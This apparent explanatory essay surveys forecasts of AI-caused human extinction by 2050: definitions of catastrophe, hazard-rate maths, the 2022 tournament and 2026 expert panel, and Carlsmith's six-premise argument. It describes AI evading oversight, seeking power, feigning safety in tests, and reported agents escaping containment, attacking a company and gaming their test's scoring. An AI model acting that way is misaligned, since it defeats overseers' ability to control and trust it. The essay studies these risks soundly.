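# Will humans survive past 2050? Forecasts of extinction from AI and who holds the pessimistic ones

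## What it means to forecast that humans will survive past 2050

Forecasters, researchers and polling firms have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity. The estimates range from 0.03% by 2050, which Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report as the median answer of a group of practised forecasters in 2022, to near certainty in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because people are answering different questions.

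Most of the forecasts concern a loss of control over AI. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) describes people building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that plans better than they do, has different aims from theirs, and works around their oversight. In this scenario, humans die because nothing in the system's aims requires them to live. AGI means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though the exact definition varies somewhat between surveys. Some writers think the danger begins only with superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A forecast of 5% expresses how likely the forecaster thinks extinction is, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

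### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

Human extinction means the death of all humans. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone lived, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* The 2022 forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined extinction slightly more loosely, as a world population under 5,000.

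The tournament defines a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Thresholds vary, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one definition that starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably no recorded event has met the 10% threshold, since Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades.

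Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It can happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand one decision after another to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody can realistically take those decisions back. The population could be large and prosperous throughout. In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, and the term applies however many people die.

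Existential catastrophe is the widest of these terms for permanent loss. It covers extinction and anything of comparable gravity, such as disempowerment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that extinction alone is too narrow because it leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent. Whether disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe is a judgement about value. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes it a separate premise of his argument and grants that people can question it. Greaves also notes that replacing humans with other intelligent, sentient beings, including machines, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Someone who thinks such a replacement would go well could even give existential catastrophe a lower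 probability than extinction.

An invented respondent, Nora, shows how much the choice of term matters. She divides what could happen by 2100 into six possibilities and counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

| What happens by 2100 | Nora's probability | Extinction | Global catastrophe | AI takeover | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control and everyone dies within five years | 2% | yes | yes | yes | | yes |
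| AI systems seize control for good; a third of humanity dies | 3% | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI systems seize control for good; few people die | 3% | | | yes | yes | yes |
| People gradually hand over control and cannot regain it | 4% | | | | yes | yes |
| Terrorists use AI to make a plague; a fifth of humanity dies, society recovers | 6% | | yes | | | |
| None of these | 82% | | | | | |
| **Her answer for each term** | | **2%** | **11%** | **8%** | **10%** | **12%** |

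Nora's beliefs are the same in every column. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nora would answer 12% to that question and 2% to the tournament's. A headline that called the 12% her estimate of the chance of human extinction would overstate it sixfold. The informal term "P(doom)", a person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, adds to this confusion because people often quote theirs without defining it.

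### Dates and conditions

A dated forecast has a deadline for the event, while an undated forecast has no deadline. Forecasters in the tournament were asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. Grace and colleagues used both kinds of forecast. They asked some researchers to estimate the chance that future AI advances would ever cause extinction or disempowerment, and asked others the same question with "within the next 100 years" added.

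The probability that an event happens by 2050 cannot exceed the probability that it happens by 2100, or ever. So if someone says "30%" without a date, we know only that their figure for 2050 is 30% or less, and they may expect nothing to happen before 2200. For extinction from any cause, an undated forecast is uninformative because, as Greaves observes, physics guarantees that humanity will end eventually. The end date of a forecast such as "within ten years" also depends on when it was made, so it is 2033 for a forecast from 2023 and 2036 for one from 2026.

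Humans will survive past 2050 only if nothing causes their extinction by then. If AI has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of survival is at most 99%, and wars, pandemics and asteroids could lower it further.

A conditional forecast holds only if some other thing happens. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from AI under different assumptions about progress to 2030. The median expert said 5% by 2050 if AI by 2030 could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and 1% if it remained a capable assistant. To turn such figures into an unconditional forecast, a person has to weight each by the chance that its condition comes true. Someone who accepted both numbers, and who thought the rapid course 30% likely and the slow one 70%, would reckon:

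0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 1% = 2.2%

Some forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to miss. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a version of Grace and colleagues' question, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They acknowledge that this may have raised the answers. A person who expects governments to step in could consistently answer 50% to their question and 5% to the original. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. A reader could accept it entirely and still expect people to be around in 2051, because they think nobody will have built superhuman AI by then. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that estimates with different conditions, horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly.

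### From a forecast for 2100 to one for 2050

Many forecasts give a figure for 2100 but none for 2050. To estimate the risk by 2050, a reader has to assume how the risk is spread over the years. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a hazard rate for extinction from natural causes of below 1 in 870,000 per year, which researchers inferred from how long the genus *Homo* has lasted.

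Suppose the hazard rate is the same number *h* every year. Humanity then gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Survival to 2050 and survival to 2100 are two powers of the same quantity, which gives a conversion that does not need *h* at all:

**survival to 2050 = (survival to 2100)^(years to 2050 ÷ years to 2100)**

If a hypothetical forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% over the next 75 years, the chance of surviving that period is 0.90. At a constant yearly risk, the chance of surviving the first 25 years is 0.90^(25/75), or 0.9655. The risk over those 25 years is therefore about 3.45%, or about 0.14% a year. (Counting from the end of 2026, the spans are 24 and 74 years and the risk is 3.4%.) Dividing 10% by three gives a close estimate of 3.3%, but this shortcut is inaccurate when the risk is high. A 90% risk over 75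 years converts to 54% over the first 25, whereas dividing by three gives 30%.

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) used the same assumption to convert the tournament's forecasts for 2023 to 2100 into yearly risks by taking the 78th root of each survival probability.

The formula assumes a constant hazard, which is doubtful for AI. Anders Sandberg, in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, separates state risks from transition risks. A state risk is an ongoing danger, such as asteroids, and a constant rate describes it well enough. A transition risk comes from passing through a single dangerous period, so the survival curve is unaffected until that period arrives and then drops by a step. If the invented forecaster's whole 10% risk comes from the arrival of superintelligence, the risk before 2050 is 10% if superintelligence arrives in 2040 and zero if it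 arrives in 2070. The formula's 3.45% is wrong in both cases, though it may be roughly right for someone who is very unsure of the date.

Even when a danger persists from year to year, a forecaster rarely knows the yearly risk, and each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that it is low. The essay *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* illustrates this with a deliberately high 5% yearly risk of nuclear war. If the risk is fixed at 5%, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%, but it rises to 17% if the forecaster starts at 5% and lowers the estimate as peaceful years pass.

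The same point matters when a reader works backwards from a forecast for 2100, because it moves risk into the early years. The invented forecaster's 10% might combine an 80% belief that AI cannot cause extinction with a 20% belief in a constant hazard that has a 50% chance of killing everyone within 75 years. The risk over the first 25 years would then be 4.1%, somewhat more than the formula gives.

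### The middle answer and the average

Surveys often summarize many answers as a single number, and for extinction the method used can change the result several-fold. Suppose ten people give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 16%, 30% and 90%. The median, the middle of the ranked list, is 5%, halfway between 4% and 6%. The mean, the sum divided by ten, is 16%. If the highest answer drops from 90% to 40%, the mean falls to 11% but the median is still 5%.

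Real answers are similarly skewed. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 AI researchers who answered the undated question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap was wider in the tournament data, where Grilo's median yearly risk of extinction from AI is 0.0129% and his mean is 0.120%, about nine times as high. He left out seven forecasts of exactly zero, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident of survival.

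The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean is the better summary for someone who gives each respondent an equal chance of being right, so neither is the single correct figure. For someone using the mean, one well-informed pessimist among ten should have a large effect on the estimate. Some evidence supports using medians on questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median forecast of the tournament's participants was markedly more accurate than their individual forecasts.

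A summary statistic can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The Harvard audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band before the event started, compared with 5% for the researchers. Kestin and Soares attribute much of that gap to self-selection, the distortion that arises when people choose for themselves whether to attend, answer or comment. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book that predicts everyone will die.

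### Who could score the forecast

A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years. A single event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so judges have to check many forecasts together. If a good forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred separate events, roughly ten should occur. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute caution that the superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-range questions in geopolitics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to AI, long horizons or unprecedented events.

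Forecasts of human extinction by 2050 are hard to check against the outcome. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts or collect a prize. If humans survive, a judge in 2051 can score every forecast but will learn little about which of the low ones was better. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 0.03% gave survival a 99.97% chance, and someone who put it at 3% gave survival a 97% chance, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03. Survival would favour the 0.03% forecast over a 90% forecast by a factor of about ten, but that evidence is still more than twenty years away.

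*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring, which tests how well forecasters predict each other's judgements. The tournament used it for questions that ran beyond 2030, so participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so it favours accurate forecasts only to the extent that those opinions are accurate. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute cite evidence that forecasters with good reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unknown whether this holds over decades.

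## The view that survival to 2050 is close to certain

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 0.3% from all causes, which implies a 99.7% chance of survival, and at 0.03% from AI. Hadshar also lists a much lower estimate by Fodor, who put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from unaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from the ones its makers intended) at 0.0005%.

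Forecasters can be this confident about survival and still be quite pessimistic. The same superforecasters gave a 3.85% chance that, by 2050, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the people alive. They were nearly certain only that at least several thousand people would survive.

### What humanity's age shows about natural hazards

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanic eruptions and disease for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. The method also covers hazards that nobody has identified yet.

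They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−μt), the continuous form of the hazard-rate formula (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If μ were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. To get a bound, one picks a probability *L* that would make the survival record an implausible piece of luck, and solves for the rate:

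**e^(−μt) = L, so μ = ln(1/L) ÷ t**

If *L* is one in a million, ln(1/*L*) is 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 gives 0.000069 a year, or about 1 in 14,500, which the paper rounds to 1 in 14,000. If *L* is one in ten, the same calculation gives 1 in 87,000. Using the roughly 2-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers this bound tenfold, to the 1 in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Because these annual rates are so small, multiplying them by 24 gives approximately the bounds for the whole period from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050.

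| Survival record | *L* | Highest yearly risk | Highest risk to the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.17% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.028% |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0028% |

The one-in-ten bounds are fairly weak, because one-in-ten luck is fairly common. *L* is also the probability of the record given the rate, which is different from the probability of the rate given the record. But even the most cautious row implies a 99.8% chance that natural causes won't wipe out humanity by 2050. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from natural causes by then at 0.0014%, below every bound in the table.

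This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. If humans need a long time to develop science, anyone who measures the record will find a long one, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that some chance development, such as language, has to happen before a species can study its own past. In a very dangerous world, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so early, and would find a short record. The correction is therefore small. At most, it raises the one-in-a-million bound by a factor of about 1.2 and the one-in-ten bound by a factor of less than 2. It becomes large only if science needs a long and almost fixed time to appear. The researchers find that implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became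 widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Other records fit the bounds too. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the highest estimate the authors cite for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen as often as every 17,000 years, which would break the 1-in-87,000 bound if each of them ended humanity. But people in South Africa thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago. (Two side figures in the paper are slightly off. It gives the odds of the e^(−20) run of luck as 1 in 200 million, and it describes one eruption every 17,000 years as exceeding the 1-in-14,000 bound. Neither slip affects the bounds.)

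This argument doesn't cover new technology, because it assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Putting *t* = 81 and *L* = 1/10 into the formula gives an upper bound of 2.8% a year, or 49% by 2050. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but 81 years of survival are too few to rule it out. An AI capable of overpowering humanity has not existed yet, so *t* is zero and every value of μ fits the record equally well.

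Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress this limit and conclude that human-made risks are probably larger. They cite John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended humanity, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly risk from natural causes. Forecasters who are nearly certain that humans will survive to 2050 therefore need reasons that concern AI itself.

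### The difficulty of killing everyone

ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually all humans, in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. The tournament's teams, whose written rationales Hadshar quotes at length, considered what an AI would have to do to bring this about.

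One team counted two million people in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the civilization around them. The tournament drew its line for extinction at 5,000 survivors, so the uncontacted tribes alone would be enough to prevent it. Another team thought that a single tribe in full isolation could outlast the worst possible bioweapon. (That would keep humanity alive, though the tournament's rules would still record an extinction if the tribe had fewer than 5,000 members.)

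Several teams also questioned whether an AI would have a reason to kill everyone. An AI trying to avoid being switched off has rivals in governments and armies, but villagers in the highlands of Papua New Guinea are no threat to it. One team compared them to raccoons, which people have no reason to exterminate. Another doubted that even a "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of an AI that turns everything it can reach into one pointless product, would search every small island for the raw material in human bodies. Other forecasters suggested that an AI might find humans useful enough to control rather than kill, or might look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful.

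Some people who hold this view doubt that an AI would have the means to cause human extinction. One team argued that intelligence can't replace the extensive laboratory work needed to create a new pathogen. They doubted that anyone, however clever, could design, build and spread a biological weapon that kills even 10% of humanity. Another rationale was that militaries have little reason to hand nuclear weapons to an AI, because delays in nuclear warfare make faster decisions worthless. An AI that meant to do without people would first have to gain control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories. The armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan could attack it while it tried. AI would also help the defenders, for example by developing vaccines and weapons against drones.

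I find it useful to separate the hazards here, because the argument from remoteness is much better against some than others.

The case for near-certain survival is strong against nuclear war and disease, which spread from populated places and weaken with distance. AI differs because it could pursue survivors on purpose. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggests this is why participants gave AI the highest extinction risk of any hazard.

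An AI might not need to pursue people to kill them. One team imagined a system that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cools the planet to suit its computers. Either change would kill people in the Sahara along with everyone else. The comparison with raccoons is not very reassuring, since humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. A forecaster who relies on remote populations must also claim that no AI will be able to change the whole planet within the next 24 years.

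### Slow technology and time to react

Many participants expected AI to progress slowly. Some teams argued that larger models and more training data would not produce AGI without further breakthroughs. Others recalled that confident predictions of AGI had failed before, or expected hostile states and criminals to hold AI back by attacking it, for instance by corrupting its training data. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, remembered sceptics citing the internet, which had done less for economic growth than people had predicted. These sceptics presumed that whoever forecasts the largest effects from a new technology is usually wrong.

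AI has since improved faster than the participants expected, and the superforecasters underestimated it most, which weakens part of this argument. But a capable system still has to be put to work before it can run anything. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. That is rapid for a new technology, but humans would still do most work then, including most of the physical work that keeps computers running.

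The superforecasters still thought extinction was unlikely when asked to assume that AGI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The 78 superforecasters who replied raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and gave 3% for extinction by 2200.

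Someone can be almost sure that AI will not cause human extinction by 2050 and still be quite worried about its effects in later centuries. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about a follow-up study of 22 people. The study's sceptical group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, although they gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next 1,000 years, they saw a 30% chance of a bad outcome from AI, which could mean either extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. This wider category accounts for some of the jump from 0.1% to 30%, but Karger reads the result as a disagreement largely about timing.

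More time reduces the risk only if people use it to control AI, and forecasters disagreed about whether they would. The optimists on one tournament team expected regulation to develop if and when AI became a risk, while the pessimists on the same team did not think regulation was possible. Other forecasters expected that people would always keep a human in the decision loop. Some argued instead that people would be tempted to give up control for the sake of efficiency, and that a sudden jump in capability would leave no time to correct a first mistake.

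### The forecasts of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers appear to be swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts and then refined their numbers and written reasons in teams.

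Besides using reciprocal scoring for the questions beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded rationales that persuaded other participants and correct forecasts of nearer events, such as a small pandemic. These are the medians for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
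| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Even the AI experts gave humanity about a 99% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2050. By that measure, both groups were confident that humanity would avoid it, although a 1.1% chance of everyone dying is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation or medicine.

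The experts and superforecasters differed more on extinction than on catastrophe. For 2050, the experts' catastrophe figure is about 7 times the superforecasters', and their extinction figure is about 37 times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median implies that roughly 4% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and 22% by the experts'. Ratios of medians are rough, but these suggest that the superforecasters' extinction figure was as low as 0.03% in large part because the last few thousand people would be hard to kill.

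Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave even lower forecasts. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, put extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.002%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.08%. This supports the confident view only modestly. The expert group had five people, and the superforecasters ranked highest because they predicted one another's forecasts well, which may only mean that they belong to a small circle whose members talk a lot.

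For all causes together, the superforecasters gave these medians:

| Outcome from any cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The experts across all fields were more pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports their median forecasts as a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100.

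The superforecasters' 0.3% total is oddly large compared with their estimates for individual causes. Their figures for extinction by 2050 from AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to about 0.04%, and their estimate for pathogens was only 0.012% by 2100. The organisers asked about the total separately, and medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Still, the sevenfold gap is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Karger says in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit very low probabilities, and that the true figures could be higher or lower.

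The wording of a question can greatly change estimates at this scale. A commenter on Hadshar's post noted that in a survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute replied to a similar comment that superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, were probably less affected by wording, though nobody had tested this on them.

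These forecasts reflect what participants believed in 2022. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument during the tournament had not led the two sides to agree either.

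Despite their low forecasts, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. They put nuclear war first only in the final survey, when dividing a $50 billion budget in a hypothetical world that had so far spent nothing on these threats.

### The forecasts of 2026

A more current reading comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute runs. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy; superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them. For Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI. It did not ask about extinction. The published highlights give the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030:

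| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The slow scenario still assumes that AI advances. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of the panel, points out that the panel's baseline scenario takes contested advances for granted, such as robots that can do household chores. If Wave 9 kept that baseline, a real stall in AI would presumably carry a risk below 1%.

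In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave an unconditional 5% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2050. In 2026, the median expert gave 5% only when assuming rapid progress. The institute recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison can't establish a trend. But it doesn't suggest that four years of surprisingly fast AI progress have made experts as a whole more afraid of a catastrophe.

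Most people would survive many of the disasters that count as a catastrophe here, but the tournament's ratios allow a crude estimate of the extinction risk. If extinction follows 4% of AI catastrophes, as the superforecasters' medians implied, the panel's 1% and 5% chances of catastrophe become 0.04% and 0.2% chances of extinction by 2050. With the AI experts' 22%, they become 0.2% and 1.1%. The panel endorsed none of these figures, and the ratios are four years old, but its answers are consistent with a chance of about 99% or better of avoiding extinction from AI by 2050.

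The panel also sees dangers other than AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share considered the other dangers substantial even without AI.

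The panel was far less optimistic about smaller disasters. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. The causes they most often expected were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

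These answers bear on the argument that people will get a warning. If a 50-death accident is more than ten times as likely as a catastrophe, the accident will probably come first, and governments will have a chance to act. Some panelists said in their rationales that they expected a smaller disaster to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

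Governments may act before a disaster. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The order did not settle the panel's question, because Anthropic had already released the models. Panelists who expected restrictions to come late had argued that governments tend to regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

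How much a warning helps depends on what it warns of. A power cut caused by a faulty AI system would prompt rules about power grids, which might do little to stop a system that was deliberately evading human control. The response also has to come in time. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

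## The view that AI poses a minority chance of extinction

Many people who work on AI expect small disasters to come first and governments to react to them, but still put the chance that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity at between 5% and 35%. They think humans will probably keep control, but that several safeguards could fail together, and they see no good reason to put the chance of that near zero. Their figures usually cover disempowerment as well as extinction, and few are limited to the years before 2050.

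### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021 at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith argues step by step for a number in this range. He estimates how likely people are to permanently lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070. He calls the systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and their model of the world is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

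Carlsmith's worry rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system whose goals differed slightly from what its makers intended could achieve those goals better with more money, more computers and no interference. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to stop it.

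He splits the scenario into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
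| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each figure assumes the previous ones, the probability of the whole chain is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%

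The first figure is a forecast of AI progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own. He sets the second high because planning is useful for much of the work people want AI to do, though he has some doubt because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do that work instead.

Carlsmith is least sure of the third premise. Developers train a system until its measured behaviour is good, but this doesn't give them direct control over its goals, so he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power. But developers only need a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters, and they can restrict its abilities and surroundings as well as shape its goals. Carlsmith thinks a dangerous system might pass its tests by pretending to be safe, though it would have to care about being deployed, benefit from deployment, and deceive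 testers who are looking for such deception.

He puts the fourth premise at 65% if the third holds. In that case, companies are already tempted to deploy systems that would seek power, and he thinks the less careful ones will. He doesn't go higher because he expects people to see smaller failures first, and because companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident.

Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of human control over the world. After a serious incident, companies could recall products and governments could ban some kinds of system. He points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents, and that people have so far declined to clone humans. But he says the response could also fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn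 from early accidents. Safe methods might cost more, so that careful developers fall behind careless ones. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

#### Changing the premises

A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith can change his figures and see how much the result moves.

| Change to two premises | Result |
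|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Raise 1 and 2 to 95% | 8.9% |
| Cut 3 and 5 to 20% | 1.3% |
| Raise 3 and 5 to 70% | 15.7% |
| Raise 3 and 5 to 90% | 26.0% |

AI has improved a great deal since 2021, and many readers would now treat the first two premises as nearly certain. Raising both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives a result of only 9.9%. The wide range of estimates in this camp must therefore come mostly from the later premises, which are about whether people can control these systems and recover when they fail.

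Recent events provide evidence both for and against those premises. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to trick it. OpenAI had thought the agents were contained and did not intend this behaviour, so the incident is some evidence for premises 3 and 4. However, the incident was small and people discovered it, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, with the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman. If this kind of correction continues, it would make premise 5 false.

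In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. His estimates had never been very stable. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

#### Objections to multiplying

People are reluctant to give any single premise a probability above 95%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, even though each step seems likely. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits the check is weak because he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

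People may also fail to imagine what the earlier premises would mean. Anyone judging premise 5 has to suppose that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. A person who had lived through that might well put the chance of complete disempowerment above 40%. Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out catastrophes that don't fit the chain, such as one caused by a system that somebody built out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for those.

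Carlsmith also gives reasons to think the number should be lower. He describes his scenario as a very specific way for the future to go, and he has a general sense that such predictions turn out wrong. He also says that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

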